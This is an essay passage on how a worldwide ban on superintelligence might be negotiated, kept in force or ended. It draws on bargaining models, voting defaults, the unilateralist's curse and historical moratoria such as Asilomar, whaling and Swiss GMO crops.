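Rivals may find it easier to make a deal while neither knows which is ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If a country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country about 5,000 units, and both would prefer it as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning.

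Waiting could therefore destroy the deal, because if a long reflection went on until one country was clearly ahead, that country would have little reason to share. The model leaves out the possibility that both sides lose control of the technology. That risk would make a deal to hold back even more attractive.

But people who bargain early may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Many people quickly sold theirs for very little, and a few insiders became very rich. A poor country might likewise accept too little money for its consent to a launch.

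### What the parties could exchange

Instead of paying cash, the builder could wait, as in the example, and also give everyone a share of the profits. To avoid a repeat of the Russian vouchers, the treaty could limit how much of their share people may sell. Forethought suggests a cap of perhaps 10% on the future resources anyone can stake in early deals. Shares would address the trade unionist's fear of having nothing left to bargain with, but wouldn't help somebody who objects to the technology itself.

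Developers could also give up superintelligence in return for permission to sell limited systems, such as AI that reads scans or designs drugs. This is probably the easiest deal to start with, because both sides benefit immediately. But sales of limited systems would pay for chips and researchers that a company could later use to break the ban, so the limits would have to cover AI that automates AI research.

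People who are ill have the strongest complaint against delay, so a ban could come with guaranteed funding for medicine. A levy of 0.1% of world output would raise over $100 billion a year, more than twice the budget of America's National Institutes of Health. That might save many lives, but it wouldn't compensate a woman with a year to live if the research took ten. Early access to experimental treatments would help her more, and it would endanger nobody else.

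If a launch went ahead, communities that rejected superintelligence could keep territory where people lived without it, somewhat as the Amish limit technology today. They would need a guarantee that outsiders would respect the border, and probably a rule that children could leave when they grew up. This would suit a people whose religion forbids them to use the technology. It wouldn't satisfy someone who believes that nobody should create a superior mind, and it wouldn't protect these communities if the launch killed everyone.

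The most ambitious deals divide up outer space. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, suppose that most people want a future that is pleasant by ordinary standards, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got all the other galaxies within reach, each group would have nearly everything it wanted. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes much the same division, in which people's present values govern nearby space.

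An offer of distant galaxies does little for someone who fears extinction, since nobody will settle them if the launch of superintelligence goes wrong. It is more useful for winning over people who think a permanent ban would waste the universe. They could accept a long delay in exchange for a claim on those galaxies, because the delay would reduce the claim's value very little.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse on trade and threats

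MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will converge on the same values, and they think trade among people who disagree is a more promising route to a very good future. Trade works best when the parties want different things, or when the same resources can satisfy both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

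People with similar values may have less to trade. Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods, and no temple can fully satisfy both. Either could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Trade also achieves little if each side always wants more resources and has its own very particular use for them.

Forethought expects superintelligence to make trade easier by supplying unbreakable contracts and tireless negotiators, but under a ban, people would have to negotiate the terms of a launch without that help. Compromise faces other obstacles too. If a few people hold all the power, nobody will represent most moral views in the negotiations. A majority can also forbid something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority, as most rich countries do with psychedelic drugs.

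Threats worry them most. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob pays her. Bob will probably wish she had never been involved, whether or not he pays. MacAskill calculates that if people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats, the future would lose only two percentage points of its value on a view that weighs good and bad equally. On a view that counts bad things 100 times as heavily as good ones, the future would be worse than nothing.

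Existing laws against blackmail and duress don't cover every threat of this kind, and MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that any legal system could exclude them all. They admit they haven't studied the subject closely. They say little has been published on it because researchers are reluctant to spread their work, since learning about threats can make threats more likely.

In the worked bargain, the builder can earn a lot of money from its ability to launch, even if it never does. A government with no wish to build superintelligence might therefore start a dangerous project so that frightened neighbours would pay it to stop. Ord gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which a man starts eating meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to give it up. He replies that people would stop making such offers if they did more harm than good. That is reasonable for vegetarians, but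 a government facing a launch next month might pay anyway, and other governments would see that the threat had worked.

### Compensating people for the risk of extinction

A harder objection to all these deals is that nobody could pay compensation after a launch that killed everyone, and the builder can't confine the risk to itself.

The bargain above avoided this problem by paying the objector before the launch to accept a risk, and by waiting until the risk was smaller. People accept similar terms when they take dangerous jobs for higher wages. But they can refuse those jobs, and they don't usually commit their children to the same risk. An objector may also say that no sum would be enough. The objector's column in the first table would then have no number, and the builder could offer nothing acceptable while any risk remained.

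Payment is even less use to David, who opposes a launch largely for the sake of people not yet born. Money would not make up for their never living, but a reduction in some other risk of extinction might. Ord describes a man who wants to fly but worries about carbon emissions, so he pays to offset twice what his flight emits. Builders could try something similar. Suppose there is a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic will wipe out humanity, and a launch carries a 1% risk of doing so. If the builders paid for defences that cut the pandemic risk to 2%, humanity's chance of surviving both would be 97.02%, compared with 97% without the deal, so David should slightly prefer the deal.

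He would have to believe that nobody would have paid for those defences otherwise. There would also have to be another risk that is cheap enough to reduce, and large enough that reducing it would offset this danger. Even then, someone who thinks people have a right not to face this danger would still object that protecting them from one risk doesn't entitle anyone to expose them to another.

### Broken promises and holdouts

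A builder that has promised to share the benefits of superintelligence may have no reason to keep its promise once it has built the system. In the example, the objector needs $30 billion to accept a launch in ten years. If the builder promises to pay $45 billion after the launch, the objector should accept only if it thinks the builder is at least two-thirds likely to pay. The objector would be safer collecting the money during the ten-year wait, but nobody can hand over in advance the cures that a superintelligence might discover.

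Forethought acknowledges that sanctions and a bad reputation won't deter a country that expects to dominate everyone else. It suggests that rivals could grow at the same pace and inspect each other, so that neither could gain a decisive lead by cheating once. They could also make short agreements and renegotiate them, but each would then race to strengthen its position before the agreement expired. Another idea is a jointly built force controlled by AI systems that enforce the treaty, though this might require AI more capable than a ban would allow.

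The objector could face a broken promise too. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors. The agreement collapsed within a decade, and the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Ord points out that even when a builder keeps its word, the people paying it can't be sure it would have acted differently without the money.

Deals among many parties can fail because each waits for the others to pay. In 2007 Ecuador offered not to drill for oil in part of Yasuní National Park if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil would earn. By 2013 it had received roughly $13 million, and the government allowed drilling. Countries that feared superintelligence might be just as slow to pay others not to build it, each hoping that someone else would. If a deal needed everyone's consent, a single government could also hold out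 for more money.

### People who refuse to name a price

Some people find the offer of payment insulting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock defines a sacred value as one to which a community gives "infinite or transcendental significance" (quoted in Econlib's *Tetlock the Prophet*), which rules out trading it for anything ordinary. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people were morally outraged when someone put a price on such a value, and then tried to reaffirm their own commitment to it.

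In one experiment, participants read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two dying boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

In a 2007 paper, the anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues reported that they had surveyed roughly 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students about hypothetical peace deals. Participants who regarded the disputed land, or the refugees' right to return, as sacred were angrier about a deal, and more supportive of violence against it, if it also offered their side money. They were less hostile if the other side made a painful symbolic concession, such as giving up a sacred claim of its own. Participants who didn't regard the issue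 as sacred were less hostile to a deal when it included money.

Superintelligence may provoke the same reaction in people who regard human life or human control of the future as sacred. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* suggests that when people believe their survival is at stake, they may stop weighing pros and cons and see the dispute as a battle between good and evil. The participants were young Israeli Jews, so people arguing about AI may behave differently.

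Sacred values aren't always fixed, however. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a trade-off they had thought taboo once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. So objectors might listen to an offer that weighed the risk of a launch against the lives of patients it could save, but reject one that offered them dividends. A developer could also use this moral framing to disguise a commercial decision. An apology for past recklessness, or a binding promise to leave humans in charge, might do more to win objectors over than a larger payment.

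### Which disagreements a deal can settle

Bargaining is most useful where people's interests conflict, since they can trade money, time and control even if their moral views never change. It can also help when they disagree about facts. Suppose a builder is confident that the risk will fall below 0.1% within ten years, and an objector is sure it won't. They can agree to launch only if independent tests show that it has. Each expects to get the outcome they want, though they would first have to agree on tests that could measure a risk that small.

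No deal will satisfy people who think the launch would be wrong on any terms, or who would not accept any payment for the danger. Others would still need the authority to overrule them, but a deal can reduce how many people they have to overrule. If 60% of states want to lift a ban and the rules require two-thirds, supporters need to win over only one in six of the remaining states.

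## What happens when no decision is reached

Even after bargaining, supporters of a launch may fall a few votes short. The outcome then depends on the default, which is whatever the rules leave in place when a proposal fails.

### The same votes under two defaults

Suppose 100 delegates represent the world. Of these, 55 favour building superintelligence and 45 oppose it, and any change in the law needs 67 votes. If a ban is in force, the 55 can't lift it, so nobody builds. If there is no ban, the 45 can't impose one, and building goes on. Whether a ban is already in force determines the result whenever between 34 and 66 delegates favour building. If 67 delegates adopted a ban, it would stay in force even if 33 of them later changed their minds.

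Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. The law usually fixes what happens after a rejection, which economists call the reversion point. Suppose a typical voter wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. She will approve up to $20 million if rejection means no money for schools, but only up to $12 million if it means $8 million.

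Before 1987, if voters in Oregon rejected a school budget, the district often had little or nothing to spend. For the next few years, a district whose budget was rejected could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this made it much harder for officials to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejection.

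A powerful government might propose to run the only licensed superintelligence project. Like the builder in the earlier bargain, it could get better terms if rejecting the proposal would lead to a careless race than if rejecting it would leave a ban in force.

The political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "veto player" for a person or body whose consent is needed to change the default. Adding a veto player makes change harder, unless the new player would accept everything the existing ones accept, in which case it has no effect. Any 34 of the 100 delegates can block a change by acting together, though no delegate can do so alone.

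Under a consensus rule, every member has a veto. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) shows that the member least willing to let a proposal pass sets the limit, however many others share its objection. If nine governments would accept a 1% risk from a launch and the tenth would accept only 0.01%, the limit is 0.01%. But a government may dislike a proposal and still stand aside, because it would lose too much future cooperation by blocking it. A ban could therefore end even if some governments don't want it to.

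The researchers also examined 366 proposals to the Antarctic Treaty meetings, which work by consensus. Members adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of proposals for new ones. Members more often deferred the new proposals, or agreed to them without a formal instrument, than recorded a failure to agree. In 2025, for example, they revised the management plan for one emperor penguin colony while still disagreeing about special protection for the species. Revisions may require less of members, which would explain some of the gap. Still, the pattern suggests that a worldwide ban would be harder to establish than to amend.

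### Questions that never reach a vote

A non-decision, in the broad sense, is any failure to decide that leaves the default in force, including a vote that falls short. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, used the word more narrowly, for cases in which a community's values, rules and balance of power keep a grievance from becoming an issue that someone has to decide. They did not count deciding not to decide, so the UN committee that voted to postpone the question of human cloning made a decision in their sense.

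One of their examples is a small American town where school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet, knowing that the town's leaders held rural values and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of a nondecision fails to separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. The two would need different remedies. A rule requiring a vote every five years would help if a chair kept the lifting of a ban off the agenda, but it would help much less if scientists who thought the ban could safely end kept quiet for fear of losing their funding. Today, engineers who doubt that their company should build superintelligence may have similar reasons to say nothing.

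### One developer is enough

With no worldwide ban in force, each developer can decide for itself. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what goes wrong when any member of a group can act alone. If N developers each go ahead with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

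With ten developers who are each 10% likely to launch, that is 65%. With twenty, it is 88%.

One developer can launch superintelligence before any collective decision is reached, even if every developer cares only about the common good. Each developer estimates how much good a launch would do. Some estimates are too high, and the most optimistic developer acts. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier, but he thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

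They suggest that anyone in this position imagine being the only one in favour and consider what the others' reluctance implies about their own estimate. In one version of their model, a person deciding with three others should act only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

The 65% figure assumes that developers judge independently. In practice they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a launch would be only 10%. But the model also leaves out the prospect of large profits, which may lead a company to launch even if it thinks the world would be better off waiting.

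*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much of human progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their own advice might not have had good results in the past. The objection is strong in most fields, where people can correct a maverick's mistakes, but weak for superintelligence, where a mistake may be final. It also relies on a historical record that can't include any unilateral act that killed everyone.

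Competition makes this default worse. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers how competition could lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers gradually displaced hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Competition could similarly push developers to race even if they would all prefer to wait.

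Assadi thinks only three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements among states, or defences good enough for a community to ignore its rivals. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding when the others fail, there is at least a 12.5% chance that competition decides. Such defences would be little help against a superintelligence launch that killed everyone, so preventing one would probably take a world government or an agreement among states.

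### Why a temporary ban might never end

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block a proposal. Bostrom and colleagues mention the Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld would release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he remained in the underworld. If ten governments could each veto lifting a ban, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system too dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would keep the ban in place.

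Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, warned that centuries of preventing irreversible change would themselves alter people's values. People would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever. Stocker similarly suggested that a collective philosophy project lasting 10,000 years might become an end in itself that nobody wanted to stop. He also doubted that 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests for such distant descendants, which is a reason to expect the reflection to end early.

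Hanson's static world is a poor description of a ban on superintelligence, which would leave most of life free to change. But people are already used to living without superintelligence. Some would also come to depend on the ban, including the inspectors who enforced it, workers whose jobs it protected, and companies selling the limited AI it allowed. These groups could keep the ban in force if they persuaded 34 of the 100 delegates.

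Bostrom suggests one way a short pause could become a "de facto permaban": people may give too much weight to what is about to happen, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Suppose people count anything that happens this year at full value and anything later at half. Launching superintelligence would bring 60 units of danger and disruption in the first year and 100 units of benefit afterwards. Launching this year looks like a loss of 10, because only the benefit is halved, while launching next year looks like a gain of 20, because both figures are halved. People would therefore postpone the launch every year, and the pause would never end.

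Procrastination can also happen without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few decades. By then, a new group will be in charge, and they may also prefer to wait. This is less likely if research keeps reducing the risk, since each new group then has less to gain from waiting.

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most circumstances. If the leading developer pauses, the pause becomes pointless once a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. An international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent because, if enforcement works, nobody anywhere can go ahead.

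### Preferring whatever is already in place

In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people tend to favour an option simply because it is the existing arrangement. They called this status quo bias. In one experiment, people imagined inheriting some money and chose how to invest it. They were more likely to choose an investment if the money was already in it. The economists also found that long-serving staff at Harvard tended to keep their old health plans, while new employees more often chose the newer ones.

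Even a little status quo bias could decide a close vote. Suppose 62 of the 100 delegates want to lift a ban, 26 want to keep it, and 12 have no firm view. If the 12 split evenly, the ban ends with 68 votes for lifting it. If all 12 vote to keep the ban because it is already in place, only 62 delegates vote to lift it, and it stays.

In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this bias. If somebody thinks increasing something would be bad, the test is to ask whether reducing it would be good. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. Someone who opposes allowing more capable AI could be asked whether she would also ban today's chatbots. If not, she needs a reason for drawing the line where it is.

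She may well have a reason, since she could say that today's chatbots can't kill everyone and a superintelligence might. The test is a challenge for people who have no such reason, and equally for those who would keep building only because it is already legal.

### A ban that must survive every review

A ban's opponents have an advantage over time, even though these arguments make a permanent ban look likely. However many times delegates renew the ban, its opponents need to win only once, provided someone launches a superintelligence before the delegates can restore it. If delegates reviewed the ban every year and each review had a 2% chance of lifting it, half of such bans would end within about 34 years, and only 13% would last a century.

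A ban has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the yearly chance of lifting it falls towards zero quickly enough. The table compares four possibilities, each starting with an average yearly chance of 2%.

| Yearly chance of lifting the ban | Bans lasting 100 years | Bans lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 13% | None |
| Falls slowly, to 1% after 50 years and 0.5% after 150 | 33% | None |
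| Halves every ten years | 74% | 74% |
| 4% for half of all bans, zero for the rest | 51% | 50% |

In the second row, the chance keeps falling in the same pattern, but the small chances still add up, so every ban eventually ends. In the third, the chance falls so quickly that a ban that survives its first few decades will probably never end.

The last row may be the most realistic, since nobody would know in advance whether the ban could ever end. Before the first review, the probability that it could never end would be 50%. If it were still in force after 34 years, that probability would be about 80%. A long series of failed votes would therefore be evidence of a permanent veto, though any single failure would be weak evidence.

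Which row applies depends partly on what the ban forbids. If safety research continues and succeeds, the chance of lifting the ban should rise. But if researchers need advanced systems to show that such systems can be safe, a ban on those systems might prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. Experts would also retire, and fewer students would enter a field where they couldn't build anything.

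Repeated votes are dangerous if a launch would be a mistake. If delegates vote every year and have a 2% chance of lifting the ban each time, there is an 87% chance they will lift it within a century, even if superintelligence never becomes safe. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with a hundred yearly votes in place of a hundred developers. People who fear extinction therefore have a reason to want fewer reviews than people who fear a permanent ban.

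### When waiting is worth the cost

Waiting has "option value" if people may learn something that improves their choice. Suppose a superintelligence is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and launching it would be worth 100 units if it were safe and −60 if it were dangerous. Launching today is then worth 20 on average. Suppose also that ten years of research would reveal which it was, but the delay would reduce the value of a safe launch to 80. If people launched only when the research showed it was safe, waiting would be worth 40 on average, twice as much as launching today.

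This calculation assumes that good news would end the ban. If the probability of that is only q, waiting is worth 40q, which is better than launching today only when q is above one half. If delegates would keep the ban whatever they learned, waiting is worth nothing. In the example of the 100 delegates, at least 12 of the 45 opponents would have to change their minds after good news, and some of them may object on grounds other than safety.

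Bostrom makes the same point about safety testing. In his model, the best policy is to launch quickly after good test results and wait after bad ones. A fixed delay can't adjust to the results in this way. But tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

Without a ban, it is hard to get people to act on evidence of danger. A company that learned its system was dangerous might launch it anyway for fear that a rival would launch first. With or without a ban, evidence is of no use if nobody can act on it.

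### Whether deadlock counts as a decision

If delegates agree beforehand that a ban will stay unless 67 of them vote to lift it, and only 55 do, the ban stays. This is still a decision because the delegates accepted the rule, even though most of them wanted to lift the ban and may object that the threshold was too high.

A failed vote to lift a ban shouldn't be treated the same as a vote to keep it. When the US Supreme Court divides equally, the lower court's judgment stands, but the tie sets no precedent for later cases. Similarly, a failed 55 to 45 vote to lift the ban could keep it in force until the next review without showing that the world had rejected superintelligence.

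A deadlock also has less authority if it extends a ban beyond what people agreed to. Suppose they adopted a ban until scientists could show that a launch was safe. If scientists later showed this and 34 delegates still blocked the launch because they disliked the technology, those delegates would be using a safety rule to impose a ban the world had never approved. They might be right to oppose superintelligence, but they would need to win support for a permanent ban. The ban would have even less authority if nobody was allowed to propose ending it.

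If a ban kept in place by deadlock lacks the authority of a decision, so does a launch of superintelligence that goes ahead because governments couldn't agree to stop it. No world body has voted to let companies build superintelligence. Companies are allowed to build it because most legal systems allow whatever they don't forbid, which is a sensible rule for activities that endanger only the people who choose them.

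## How temporary bans have ended, and what would end this one

Governments and scientists have imposed temporary bans on other activities. Some ended within months, and others have lasted for decades. The table compares six.

| Ban | Who could end it | What that took | If nobody acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain recombinant-DNA experiments (1974) | The scientists observing it | Broad agreement at a conference | The pause continued | Ended after seven months |
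| US funding for certain virus research (2014) | The US government | An executive decision | The pause continued | Ended after three years |
| Commercial whaling (agreed 1982) | The International Whaling Commission | Three-quarters of votes cast | The ban stays | Still in force |
| Growing genetically modified crops in Switzerland (2005) | The Swiss parliament | A simple majority against renewal | The ban lapses | Renewed until the end of 2030 |
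| Antarctic mining (agreed 1991) | The Antarctic Treaty's voting members | Unanimity until 2048 | The ban stays | Still in force |
| Deep-seabed mining (no agreed rules) | The International Seabed Authority | Consensus on rules | Governments disagree | Unresolved |

### Two pauses that ended

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the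 following years as researchers gained experience.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It ended the pause in December 2017, after the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects one by one. President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

Nobody had shown that either kind of research was safe. The pauses ended because a small group of experts wrote rules that let some of the work go ahead. Critics of Asilomar objected that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments were deciding whether to allow them. The approach also relied on learning from experience, which is possible when an accident might affect only one laboratory but not when it might kill everyone.

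### Forty years without commercial whaling, for some

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the mid-1980s. The whaling convention, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), requires three-quarters of the votes cast for such a change, so the ban passed with one more vote than it needed. The Commission also promised to assess the ban's effects by 1990 and consider new limits.

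The Commission's scientists then developed a cautious method for setting catch limits and unanimously recommended it. When the Commission failed to adopt the method in 1993, the chair of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to permit commercial hunting. Governments couldn't agree on how to supervise the whalers, and many had come to oppose whaling on moral grounds, regardless of how many whales there were.

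In 2006 supporters of whaling won a resolution, by 33 votes to 32, declaring the ban no longer necessary. To set new catch limits they would have needed 49 of those 65 votes. Japan proposed in 2018 that a simple majority should be enough, according to *2018* (Animal Welfare Institute, 2018), a campaign group's account of that year's meeting. The Commission rejected the proposal. Kessler (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that the latest attempt to move back towards commercial whaling, a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda, was withdrawn on the last day of this year's meeting.

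But the ban has never bound every country. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged formal objections, which exempted them. Peru and Japan later withdrew theirs, but Norway and Russia did not, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, Iceland in 2006, and Japan after it left the Commission in 2019. The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) reports that Iceland's government now plans its own permanent ban.

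Opponents of whaling could keep the ban in place with little more than a quarter of the votes, and countries determined to keep whaling could ignore it. Whale populations can survive a few countries opting out, but a ban on superintelligence might fail if a single capable country did so.

### A five-year ban in its third decade

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, against the wishes of their government and parliament (Marjanović 2026, *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*). The ban lapses unless parliament renews it, which parliament has done five times, most recently in 2025. It now runs until the end of 2030 (Swissinfo, *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*), by which time it will have lasted 25 years.

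According to the Swiss Federal Administration, a national research programme that ran from 2007 to 2011 found no environmental risks specific to genetically modified crops. Parliament still extended Switzerland's ban on growing them in 2013. The University of St. Gallen's *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* argues that increasing scientific certainty about the plants' safety is a reason to rethink the ban.

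The latest extension of Switzerland's genetic engineering moratorium happened partly because a replacement law was late. Parliament had asked the government to draft a law on plants bred with newer techniques by mid-2024. The government wanted to study the European Union's plans first, then decided to write a separate law, and put off its proposal until 2026. A parliamentary committee therefore suggested extending the moratorium by two years (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums*, 2024). The government asked for five, which annoyed the business lobby economiesuisse (*Gentech-Moratorium*). The lower house agreed to five years by 153 votes to 42 (blue News, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*, 2025).

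Extending the ban is easy because it disrupts so little. The committee found no noticeable effect on the Swiss economy. Research, field trials and imports of approved genetically modified food all remain legal.

Parliament had to vote each time to keep the ban, so these extensions were decisions, unlike the Whaling Commission's long deadlock. The expiry date forced those votes but didn't make anybody more willing to end the ban. It may even have made delay easier, since officials who hadn't finished the replacement law could ask for more time.

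Pressure may now come from abroad. Schuller reports in *Gentech* that the European Parliament has decided to treat some plants made with newer techniques like conventional ones, and that both sides in Switzerland are calling for action. Opponents of the crops have collected enough signatures to force a national vote on stricter rules.

### Mining in Antarctica and on the seabed

The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. Until 2048, changing it takes the consent of every country with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, currently 29. After that, any of them can call a review conference. Ending the ban would still require ratification by three-quarters of the voting countries, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules for mining would have to be in force. A dissatisfied country could get around a holdout by withdrawing. If a conference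 adopts an amendment that hasn't taken effect within three years, the country can announce its withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. Hardly anybody has pressed for change, probably because minerals are much cheaper to mine elsewhere.

Demand for seabed minerals is stronger. Under the UN's law of the sea, miners need a contract from the International Seabed Authority to work in international waters, and the Authority has never agreed on rules for commercial mining. In June 2021 Nauru, which was sponsoring a mining company, triggered a clause giving the Authority two years to finish them. The deadline passed in July 2023, and two years later the Authority's Council still hadn't agreed on the rules.

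The clause directs the Council to consider and provisionally approve applications made after a missed deadline, but governments dispute whether the Council may refuse one. The Council adopts mining rules by consensus, so a single objector can hold them up. But if the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, it passes unless two-thirds of the Council votes against it. Opponents of mining therefore benefit from deadlock over the rules, and miners would benefit from deadlock over a recommended application, so each side has some reason to hold out in the hope that the dispute is decided under the procedure that favours it.

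In April 2025, without waiting for the answer, the company applied for permission from the United States, which never joined the treaty and has its own seabed mining law. A developer facing a ban on superintelligence might likewise look for a government outside the agreement.

### What goes with an ending

Six cases are too few to show what ends a ban. If someone compared them on ten irrelevant features, each shared by two cases at random, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one feature matched exactly the two pauses that ended. The six are also all well known, partly because people fought over them, and a pause that ended quietly is less likely to make the list. None of these activities had stakes comparable to those of superintelligence, although engineering a pandemic virus comes closest.

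Still, some of the differences make sense. A small, competent body could end each of the research pauses without the agreement of people who opposed the work on principle. Biologists also badly wanted to get back to recombinant DNA, whereas few people want whale meat or Antarctic minerals enough to fight for them year after year.

The effect of measurable criteria is harder to assess. Neither research pause began with a test that scientists had to pass, and both ended when officials or scientists agreed on how to judge individual projects. The whaling scientists produced a precise method for setting catch limits, but it didn't end the ban because many governments no longer cared only about the number of whales. Criteria help only if the people who apply them accept that meeting them is enough to end the ban.

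Demand for superintelligence would probably exceed demand for anything in the table, so a ban on it is unlikely to last merely because nobody bothers to challenge it, as the Antarctic ban may have. People would repeatedly try to lift the ban and to get around it.

### Who would certify a scientific consensus?

The Statement on Superintelligence, as Hardin quotes it, calls for scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". This is stricter than consensus that it *can* be done safely, because scientists would have to judge the developers and regulators as well as the machine. They might agree that a design was controllable and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow the instructions.

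The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or who counts as one. A survey of everyone who publishes on AI might give a different result from a survey of safety specialists. A panel would be easier to manage, but its result would depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose organisers randomly draw 40 members, the size of the UN's scientific panel on AI, from a field in which 90% are convinced that a launch would be safe and 10% never will be. The panel would be unanimous only 1.5% of the time, but it would have no more than four dissenters 63% of the time and reach a three-quarters majority more than 99% of the time. A small group of permanent sceptics could therefore block consensus indefinitely if consensus meant unanimity, but would have almost no effect if it meant a three-quarters majority.

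A low threshold is also risky, because the sceptics might be right. It would help to ask experts, before the research began, what results would change their minds. A sceptic who had named a demanding test would then have to explain why she still objected after a system passed it, and an enthusiast would have to explain why he was still confident after his favourite method failed. This wouldn't work for experts who thought no test could be informative, so a panel would have to decide in advance how to count them.

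### Who would certify public buy-in?

"Strong public buy-in" could mean a favourable opinion poll, a referendum, or votes in national parliaments. Polls are the easiest to arrange but also to manipulate, because support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. A worldwide referendum would give a clearer result, but some governments would never hold a free one. If every country had to approve separately, a single population or government that objected could keep the ban in place.

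The public may also stay unconvinced long after scientists are satisfied. In 2014, about twenty years after genetically modified foods went on sale, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered them safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults, according to surveys by the Pew Research Center. If superintelligence divided scientists and the public in the same way, it would meet the Statement's first condition and fail the second. The public might have good reasons for refusing that a safety finding would not address, such as a fear of losing control over their lives.

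Britain has followed a procedure similar to the one the Statement calls for, on a much smaller question. Its ban on pregnancies with genetically altered embryos allowed Parliament to make an exception for a technique that uses a donor's mitochondria to prevent inherited disease. The fertility regulator convened a scientific panel, which found no evidence that the technique was unsafe. The regulator also consulted the public and reported broad support. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128. The regulator licensed a clinic two years later and still has to approve each case.

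Named bodies answered each question. The scientific standard was an absence of evidence of danger, which the panel could meet. That standard would be much too weak for superintelligence. The technique's risks also fall mainly on children whose parents have chosen it, and doctors can stop using it if something goes wrong.

Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, cites Britain's early regulation of IVF in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* as a reason to think the country could lead efforts to halt superintelligence. He repeats the Statement's two conditions but does not propose a regulator to certify that they have been met.

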